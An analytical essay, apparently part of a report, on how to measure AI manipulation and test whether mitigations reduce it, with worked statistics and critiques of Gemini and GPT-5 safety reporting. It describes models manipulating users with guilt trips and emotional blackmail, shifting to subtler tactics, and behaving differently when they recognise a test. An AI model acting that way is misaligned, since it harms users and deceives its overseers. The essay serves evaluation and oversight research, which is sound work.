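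Gemini 3 Pro did have a higher propensity than Gemini 2.5 Pro, using manipulative cues more often both when told to persuade a simulated user and when asked only to help the user reach a decision. The section doesn't give the rates, and the summary table at the front of the report mentions only efficacy, so someone who read only the table would miss the increase. Akbulut and colleagues later reported a rate of 1.9% for Gemini 3 Pro when it was asked only to help, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the rate had risen.

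The description of elicitation covers only instructions to the model. The CCL concerns misuse, and a determined misuser could also train a model to be more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments. The efficacy result is therefore better read as what someone could achieve with a prompt than as the most a misuser could achieve.

Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro would produce harmful material on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Using their own classifier, they found a low rate of overtly harmful responses, but the section doesn't give the figure. Three months later, Kowal and colleagues found that the model complied with almost any persuasion request. The two findings may both be right if the prompts differed or the testers counted different things. Readers could have checked this if the rate and some sample prompts had been published.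 The ethics committee's approval protects participants and is not a review of the results.

Akbulut and colleagues filled many of these gaps, and King writes that Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run the same kind of study. But the company had released Gemini 3 Pro four months earlier, so anyone deciding in November 2025 whether to use the model for financial advice had only the shorter account.

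Reports on later models may contain even less information about manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) contains no manipulation result. It relies on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached none of the framework's levels, and on an assessment that the new model has no meaningful new capabilities in the areas covered. This is reasonable for efficacy, which probably changes little if capabilities change little. It is less reasonable for propensity, because a small change in training or tone could make a model flatter users more without making it more capable.

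### The case for short reports

Developers can reasonably keep some details out of these reports, partly for security, since a prompt that reliably makes a model manipulate people would be useful to a scammer. Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to give governments relevant information, subject to protections for sensitive material, if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The security argument covers the prompts and the most effective messages, but not a confidence interval, a judge's false-positive rate or the number of people in a control group, which wouldn't help a scammer.

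Google DeepMind published the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash only a month apart, which is too little time to run nine experiments with 10,000 people for each model. According to Fortune, Google said at the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. A critic replied that versions adapted for particular tasks can behave very differently from the original. A workable compromise would be to run the large experiment once per family and a quick cue count on every version, and to state on each card which model produced each figure.

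Developers can also argue that a standard table with one line per risk makes models easier to compare, which is true only if each line measures the same thing for every model. Google DeepMind warns that results from its improved automated safety tests are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. A short entry would support comparison much better if it named the control, the outcome and the version of the test.

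A long report can also be unclear. The safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model, is 217 pages long, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also accuses Google of choosing different older models for different comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy.

The most useful additions would fit on half a page:

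- The rate in each group for every main outcome, with counts and intervals.
- The cue rate with and without instructions to manipulate, and the judge's error rates.
- The exact model version, including any special mode, and the date of the test.
- The alert threshold, how the company chose it, and every change to it since.
- The names of any outside testers, what they could see, and whether the company could edit their findings.

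Developers are most likely to resist publishing the threshold, because the decision also rests on expert judgement and a single number could give a false impression of precision. They could publish the number and still depart from it, as long as they explained why. If a company raised its threshold from 4 to 6 the month after a model scored 5, readers could judge the explanation for themselves.

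## Testing whether a mitigation reduced manipulation

A developer whose model manipulates people too often can try to reduce how often the model attempts manipulation, how many people see the attempts (exposure), or how much the attempts affect those people. The table shows what the usual mitigations might look like on the investment platform.

| Mitigation | On the investment platform | Should reduce |
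|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to prefer replies that argue from fees and returns | Attempts |
| System prompt | The platform tells the model to give both sides and never appeal to guilt | Attempts |
| Output classifier | A second model reads each reply and blocks the manipulative ones | Exposure |
| Warning or label | A notice tells users that an AI wrote the advice | Effects |
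| Usage monitoring | Staff review flagged conversations and fix the cause or close accounts | Exposure, after a delay |

Suppose a million customers use the platform, 9% of them see a guilt trip, and a guilt trip changes the decision of 6% of those who see it. About 5,400 people then make a different choice, and halving either percentage would halve that number. A tester has to measure the quantity that the mitigation changes. Counting cues in the model's raw output would miss the benefit of an output classifier, because the classifier doesn't change what the model writes. A warning could stop guilt trips from changing anyone's decision without lowering the cue count.

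Monitoring figures usually measure how well a system detects problems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude models assess each of their own conversations for signs of misuse. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures don't measure how much harm the system prevented, and they mostly concern people misusing the model rather than the model manipulating people.

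When manipulation is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more harmless conversations than manipulative ones. If 300 conversations in a million were manipulative, a detector with these error rates would catch 234 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could work through the flagged conversations by priority, but blocking them all automatically would interrupt about 43 harmless conversations for each manipulative one.

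### Published claims of reduction

OpenAI published two claims of improvement in 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* compared GPT-5 before and after an update that October. Academic researchers tested labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Yue and colleagues (third row of the table) and Costello and colleagues (fourth row) experimented with instructions.

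| Change | Measure | Comparison | Result | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies | New model against old | More than 25% fewer | Effects on users |
| October update to GPT-5 | Responses that fall short of OpenAI's guidelines on emotional reliance | Updated version against the August one | About 80% fewer in real use | Whether users became less dependent |
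| Benign instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Emotional blackmail, scored from 0 to 10 | Same model with its usual instructions | 1.03 points lower | Effects on people |
| Instruction to give only accurate information | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Same model without the instruction | Much less power to promote the belief | Effects on topics with true facts on both sides |
| AI label on a message | Change in support for a policy | Human label, or no label | No significant difference | Effects in a conversation |

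Only the last two rows measure effects on people, and the label had no detectable effect. OpenAI's figures aren't manipulation scores either. Its guidelines on emotional reliance come closest to addressing manipulation. They cover attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and Yue and colleagues count creating dependency as a manipulation strategy.

### Three measurements of one update

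OpenAI measured the October update in three ways, which makes the claim unusually easy to examine. The table shows the percentage reduction in undesired responses. The middle column is calculated from the published compliance rates, shown in brackets.

| | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (27% to 92% compliant) | 39% |
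| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (77% to 91%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (50% to 97%) | 42% |

The headline figure of 65% to 80% matches the first column. The clinicians found smaller reductions, which is puzzling because they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If both reductions applied to the same conversations, the updated model would give at least 74% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39% fewer.

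The figures may not conflict. The clinicians rated difficult conversations, where improvement may be harder. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and random disagreement tends to shrink a measured difference. But a reader can't tell whether 39% is too low or 65% is too high. OpenAI reports the reductions the clinicians found but not the underlying rates, so 39% could mean a fall from 60% to 37% or from 10% to 6%.

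The automated test has a different problem, which is that its choice of prompts may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built the new tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose an old and a new model each manipulate on 200 of 1,000 prompts, and only 40 of those prompts are the same. On a test made from the old model's 200 failures, the old model would manipulate on 100% of prompts and the new one on 20%. That looks like an 80% reduction, although the two models are equally manipulative across the 1,000 prompts. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates don't represent average use, and the percentage reduction may not either.

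The estimates from real conversations avoid this selection but depend on finding rare events. Only about 0.03% of messages suggest heightened emotional attachment, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding them requires accepting some false positives. The company had also made other changes, such as redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks, so its figures can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining the model.

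### Instructions and labels

Yue and colleagues showed that a system prompt can change the kind of manipulation as well as the amount. They told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritise objective, complete information and the user's autonomy, and to avoid hidden steering. Its score fell by 1.41 points for creating dependency and by 1.03 for emotional blackmail, but rose for four subtler strategies, including obfuscation and tactical deception.

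Yue and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect more cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. The increase in the simulated user's resistance supports this reading, but a model that had replaced blunt tactics with subtle ones might produce the same scores.

They also ran the opposite test, with instructions to push the user towards a particular outcome. Fabrication fell by 0.60 points under the benign instructions and by 0.47 under the harmful ones, so most of the fall can't be credited to the benign content. A researcher who tested only the benign instructions would probably have missed this. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions made much difference to the simulated user's resistance, so a prompt that helps one model may do little for another.

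Labels are easier to test on people. In the 2025 labelling trial, messages moved participants' views on policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labels had no significant effect on how far participants changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. This was not because participants ignored or distrusted the labels, since 94.6% of those who saw one believed it.

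Other studies seem to disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. The studies may disagree largely because they measure different outcomes. People can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In another study the survey covers, learning that an AI had written some advice lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their intention to use the advice. A company that tests a warning label should therefore measure beliefs or decisions, not opinions of the chatbot.

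### Why fewer cues need not mean less effect

A mitigation can remove the most noticeable cues and leave the most effective ones. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, each with at most one cue, a blunt guilt trip changes the decision of 2% of the people who see it, and a subtle one changes the decision of 12%.

| | Blunt cues | Subtle cues | All cues | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mitigation | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.0 |
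| After, if blunt cues disappear | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8 |
| After, if subtle cues replace some of them | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.4 + 3.6 = 4.0 |

In the second row, the developer could report a 60% cut in manipulative cues, but the number of changed decisions fell by only 30%. In the third row, the number of cues halved and the effect did not change.

Two correlational findings suggest that cues differ in this way. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in belief, so removing them may not make a model less influential. In CogManip, the simulated user's resistance fell much more with higher scores for some strategies than for others.

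It is less clear whether training pushes models towards subtler tactics. In 13,000 conversations, Yue and colleagues found no cases of two crude tactics: flatly denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood. They suggest that ordinary safety training penalises these tactics heavily and that models use more covert ones instead. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after that training.

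### A comparison that isolates the change

A credible test of a mitigation needs at least six things:

1. The same prompts and settings for the old and new versions.
2. Additional prompts that nobody used while developing the mitigation.
3. A judge that testers have checked again on the new version's replies.
4. A check that the new version is still useful.
5. An outcome measured in people, if the claim concerns people.
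6. A repeat of the main measurements after release.

Using the same prompts makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose a tester gives 500 prompts to both versions and finds a cue in 45 replies from the old version (9%) and 30 from the new one (6%). If the tester treats these as separate samples, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. But suppose 20 prompts produced a cue from both versions, 25 only from the old one and 10 only from the new one. The 20 shared failures say nothing about the difference, so a paired test leaves them out:

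(25 − 10) ÷ √(25 + 10) = 2.5 standard errors

The same replies now give reasonably strong evidence of an improvement.

An improved score still doesn't show that the mitigation caused the improvement. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A new model may also differ from the old one in its size, training data and tone. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends distinguishing tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A claim that a mitigation worked needs the second kind of test. This is simple when the mitigation is a system prompt, since the tester can run the same model with and without the extra instructions.

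The effect of training is harder to isolate, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences. Their judge then rated 5.88% of its coherent responses to other questions as misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to human interests. A developer should therefore compare the mitigated model with a copy that received the same amount of unrelated training.

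The fairest way to test a change to a live product is to randomly assign users to the old or new version during the same weeks. If everyone gets the new version on the same day, a later fall in manipulation may come from a change in who uses the product or what they ask about.

### When the judge misses more

A mitigation can also lower a score by making manipulation harder for the judge to recognise. For example, the true rate might stay at 10% while the new version's subtler wording reduces the judge's sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.60.

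| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Observed rate | 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.3% | 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 6.9% |
| Corrected using the old error rates | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Corrected using the new error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The score falls by 33% even though actual manipulation is unchanged. Applying the correction formula with the old error rates increases the apparent reduction to 37%.

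Finding the problem does not take many labels. In this example, the judge passes about 93% of the new version's replies, and 4.3% of those passed replies contain a cue. If people read 300 passed replies from each version, chosen at random, they should find about 13 with a cue from the new version and about two from the old one. The readers shouldn't know which version produced each reply, because they may expect the new one to be better.

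The judge must also stay the same. Gupta and colleagues rescored one fixed set of model outputs with different judge versions and different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off. The share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A developer who switched from the strictest set-up to the most lenient between two measurements could report a 71% reduction without changing the model. To avoid this, testers should keep the old version's replies and have one judge score them together with the new version's.

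### Refusals and lost helpfulness

A chatbot can lower its manipulation score by refusing more prompts, even if its answers are just as manipulative. Suppose the old version answers all 500 test prompts about savings, and 45 replies contain a manipulation cue. The new version refuses 200 of the prompts, and 27 of its 300 answers contain a cue. Its score falls from 9% to 5.4%, a 40% reduction, but 9% of its answers still contain a cue. Testers should report the overall cue rate, the refusal rate, and the cue rate among answered prompts.

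Refusals can also do harm. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals but would not direct anyone to help. Anthropic recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

Manipulation tests also need to check whether the model still persuades people rationally when it should. A user who asks which fund suits a 20-year investment should still get a clear recommendation and the reasons for it. A model that avoids guilt trips by listing "points to consider" instead is less useful. Testers can ask users afterwards what fee each fund charges. If fewer users know after talking to the new version than after talking to the old one, the mitigation may have weakened the rational persuasion it was supposed to protect.

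General tests of ability are useful, but they don't show whether a mitigation made a model less helpful in the conversations it targeted. OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better in sensitive conversations. It reports that the updated model scored 44% on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, compared with 46% for the August version, and that the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Many people would accept these small losses in exchange for better responses to someone in crisis, but they would also need to know whether the model became less helpful in those conversations.

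### How many people a trial needs

A mitigation usually has a smaller effect on people than the conversation itself, so testing it takes a larger experiment. Suppose 45% of people who start on the opposite side change their minds after talking to the old version. The sample-size formula used for the guilt-trip experiment gives about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, and about 4,300 per group for a fall to 42%.

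A third group that has a neutral conversation makes the result much easier to interpret. If 35% of that group change their minds anyway, the old version added ten percentage points and the new one adds five. The developer could then say that the model's influence had halved, rather than that 11% fewer people changed their minds. With 1,500 people in each group, the result would be statistically significant, but the estimate that influence had halved would be very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the reduction from about 20% to 80%. As in the guilt-trip experiment, the conversations must also contain the same facts.

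In ordinary use, the effect is diluted further because most users never receive a cue. Suppose a guilt trip raises the share of users who choose the riskier fund from 35% to 41%, but only one user in ten receives one. Removing every guilt trip would lower the overall share by 0.6 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 100,000 users per group. A large platform could run such a trial, but an academic team almost certainly couldn't. The team would do better to give everyone in one group the cue and estimate separately how often real users receive it.

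Following people over time makes a study more expensive. If 30% of participants don't return for a second survey, a study that needs 1,500 people per group in that survey has to recruit about 2,200 per group at the start. The second survey matters most for warnings, which people may stop noticing, and for companion chatbots, where pressure could build up over weeks.

The model needs follow-up too. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a NIST report that found monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it. The paper also cites American guidance that companies making AI medical devices should set out in advance how they will modify a device and validate the changes. A chatbot developer could commit to repeating its manipulation test after every major update.

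### Training towards the test

Gasser and his co-authors mainly worry about what happens when a measurement becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. One example Gasser and his co-authors give is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test.

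Gasser and colleagues go further and argue that AI models adapt to a test while taking it, without anyone intervening. This seems overstated, because a model normally adapts to a test only if somebody uses that test, or something much like it, in training. But developers can easily do this without meaning to cheat. OpenAI says its detailed guides to good and bad responses help it both teach the model and track its performance. That is a sensible way to build a product, but a rise from 27% to 92% on a test based on such a guide mainly shows that the model learned the guide.

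Testers can check for this by keeping some kinds of manipulation, as well as some prompts, out of training. A developer could train a model to avoid four of the eight cues listed by Akbulut and colleagues, then test it on all eight. If use of the four trained cues fell by 80% and use of the others by 5%, the model would have learned to avoid particular cues. If use of all eight fell by a similar amount, the developer would have much better evidence of a general improvement. The developer would train the final product against all eight, so the cues held back for testing would have to come from another team's list.

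Outside tests help for the same reason. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. A similar exchange of manipulation tests would give each company results on a test it had not trained for.

The format of the test can also create a loophole. If a developer trains and tests a mitigation only on single prompts, the first reply may improve while the fifth stays the same. In Anthropic's example, as Kumari describes it, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. A single-prompt test would miss this, and it would also miss a model gradually wearing down a user. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations, which fail if any reply is inappropriate. Under that rule, the model should be tested with and without the mitigation over the same number of turns, because a longer conversation has more chances to fail.

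Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found this in its own models. An improvement under test conditions may therefore not extend to ordinary use.

Even a test built honestly becomes less useful as developers adapt to it. Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation should expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. They list warning signs such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and gains on the test that don't appear in real use. If a company's manipulation score falls to almost zero while customer complaints stay level, the company should probably suspect the test first.

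### Matching the wording to the evidence

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. Gupta and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme with three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect in realistic use. If the effect is on people, this normally requires data from people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and researchers obtain it by changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations.

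The scheme was developed for research on deception and similar failures, but it also works for mitigations. The table applies it to claims a developer might make.

| Wording | Kind of evidence | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We added a safeguard" | None of the three | A record of the change |
| "Our judge flagged fewer replies to these prompts" | Behavioural | The same prompts, settings and judge for both versions |
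| "The new version uses fewer manipulative cues in conversations about money" | Behavioural | Also new prompts, a recheck of the judge, and refusal rates |
| "Our training reduced manipulative cues" | Behavioural and causal | Also a comparison model that differs only in that training |
| "People are manipulated less" | Functional | A randomised trial that separates manipulation from good arguments, in realistic conditions |
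| "Our safeguard means that our users are manipulated less" | Functional and causal | A randomised trial of the safeguard on the real product, with follow-up |

Gupta and colleagues don't require researchers to establish these in order. A small experiment might show that one instruction reduces guilt trips without showing whether guilt trips matter. Their rule is that a claim should be no stronger than its evidence. OpenAI's statement that undesired responses became 65% to 80% less common is a behavioural claim, and OpenAI has the right kind of data to support it, despite the weaknesses above. A journalist or regulator who took the same figures to mean that users had become 80% less dependent on ChatGPT would be making a functional claim without functional evidence.

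### Acting before the evidence is complete

A serious objection to waiting for strong evidence is that a trial with thousands of people takes months, and in that time a model may pressure vulnerable users every day. If missing a danger does far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard, waiting is a mistake. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people used calls for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Action on risks like manipulation is especially easy to delay this way because they are so hard to measure.

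They reply that people can act on uncertain evidence and still describe it honestly. A few bad transcripts can justify monitoring, outside testing or a new instruction to the model, but not an announcement that manipulation has fallen by 60%. On the investment platform, the company could ban appeals to guilt today and say, "we have told the model not to do this and are measuring whether it works".

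This reply is convincing for safeguards that have few drawbacks and are easy to reverse, but less so for those with real drawbacks, such as a classifier that blocks thousands of harmless conversations or a rule that makes a chatbot refuse people in distress. A developer may need better evidence to keep one of these safeguards, even if introducing it quickly was right. Exaggerated claims also do harm, because a company that believes it has already cut manipulation by 60% has less reason to look for a safeguard that works.

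Developers can often introduce a safeguard and measure its effect at the same time. If a platform can't give everyone a new safeguard on the same day, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with those still waiting. If a delay would leave people in danger, the platform should give everyone the safeguard immediately and accept weaker evidence about how well it worked.
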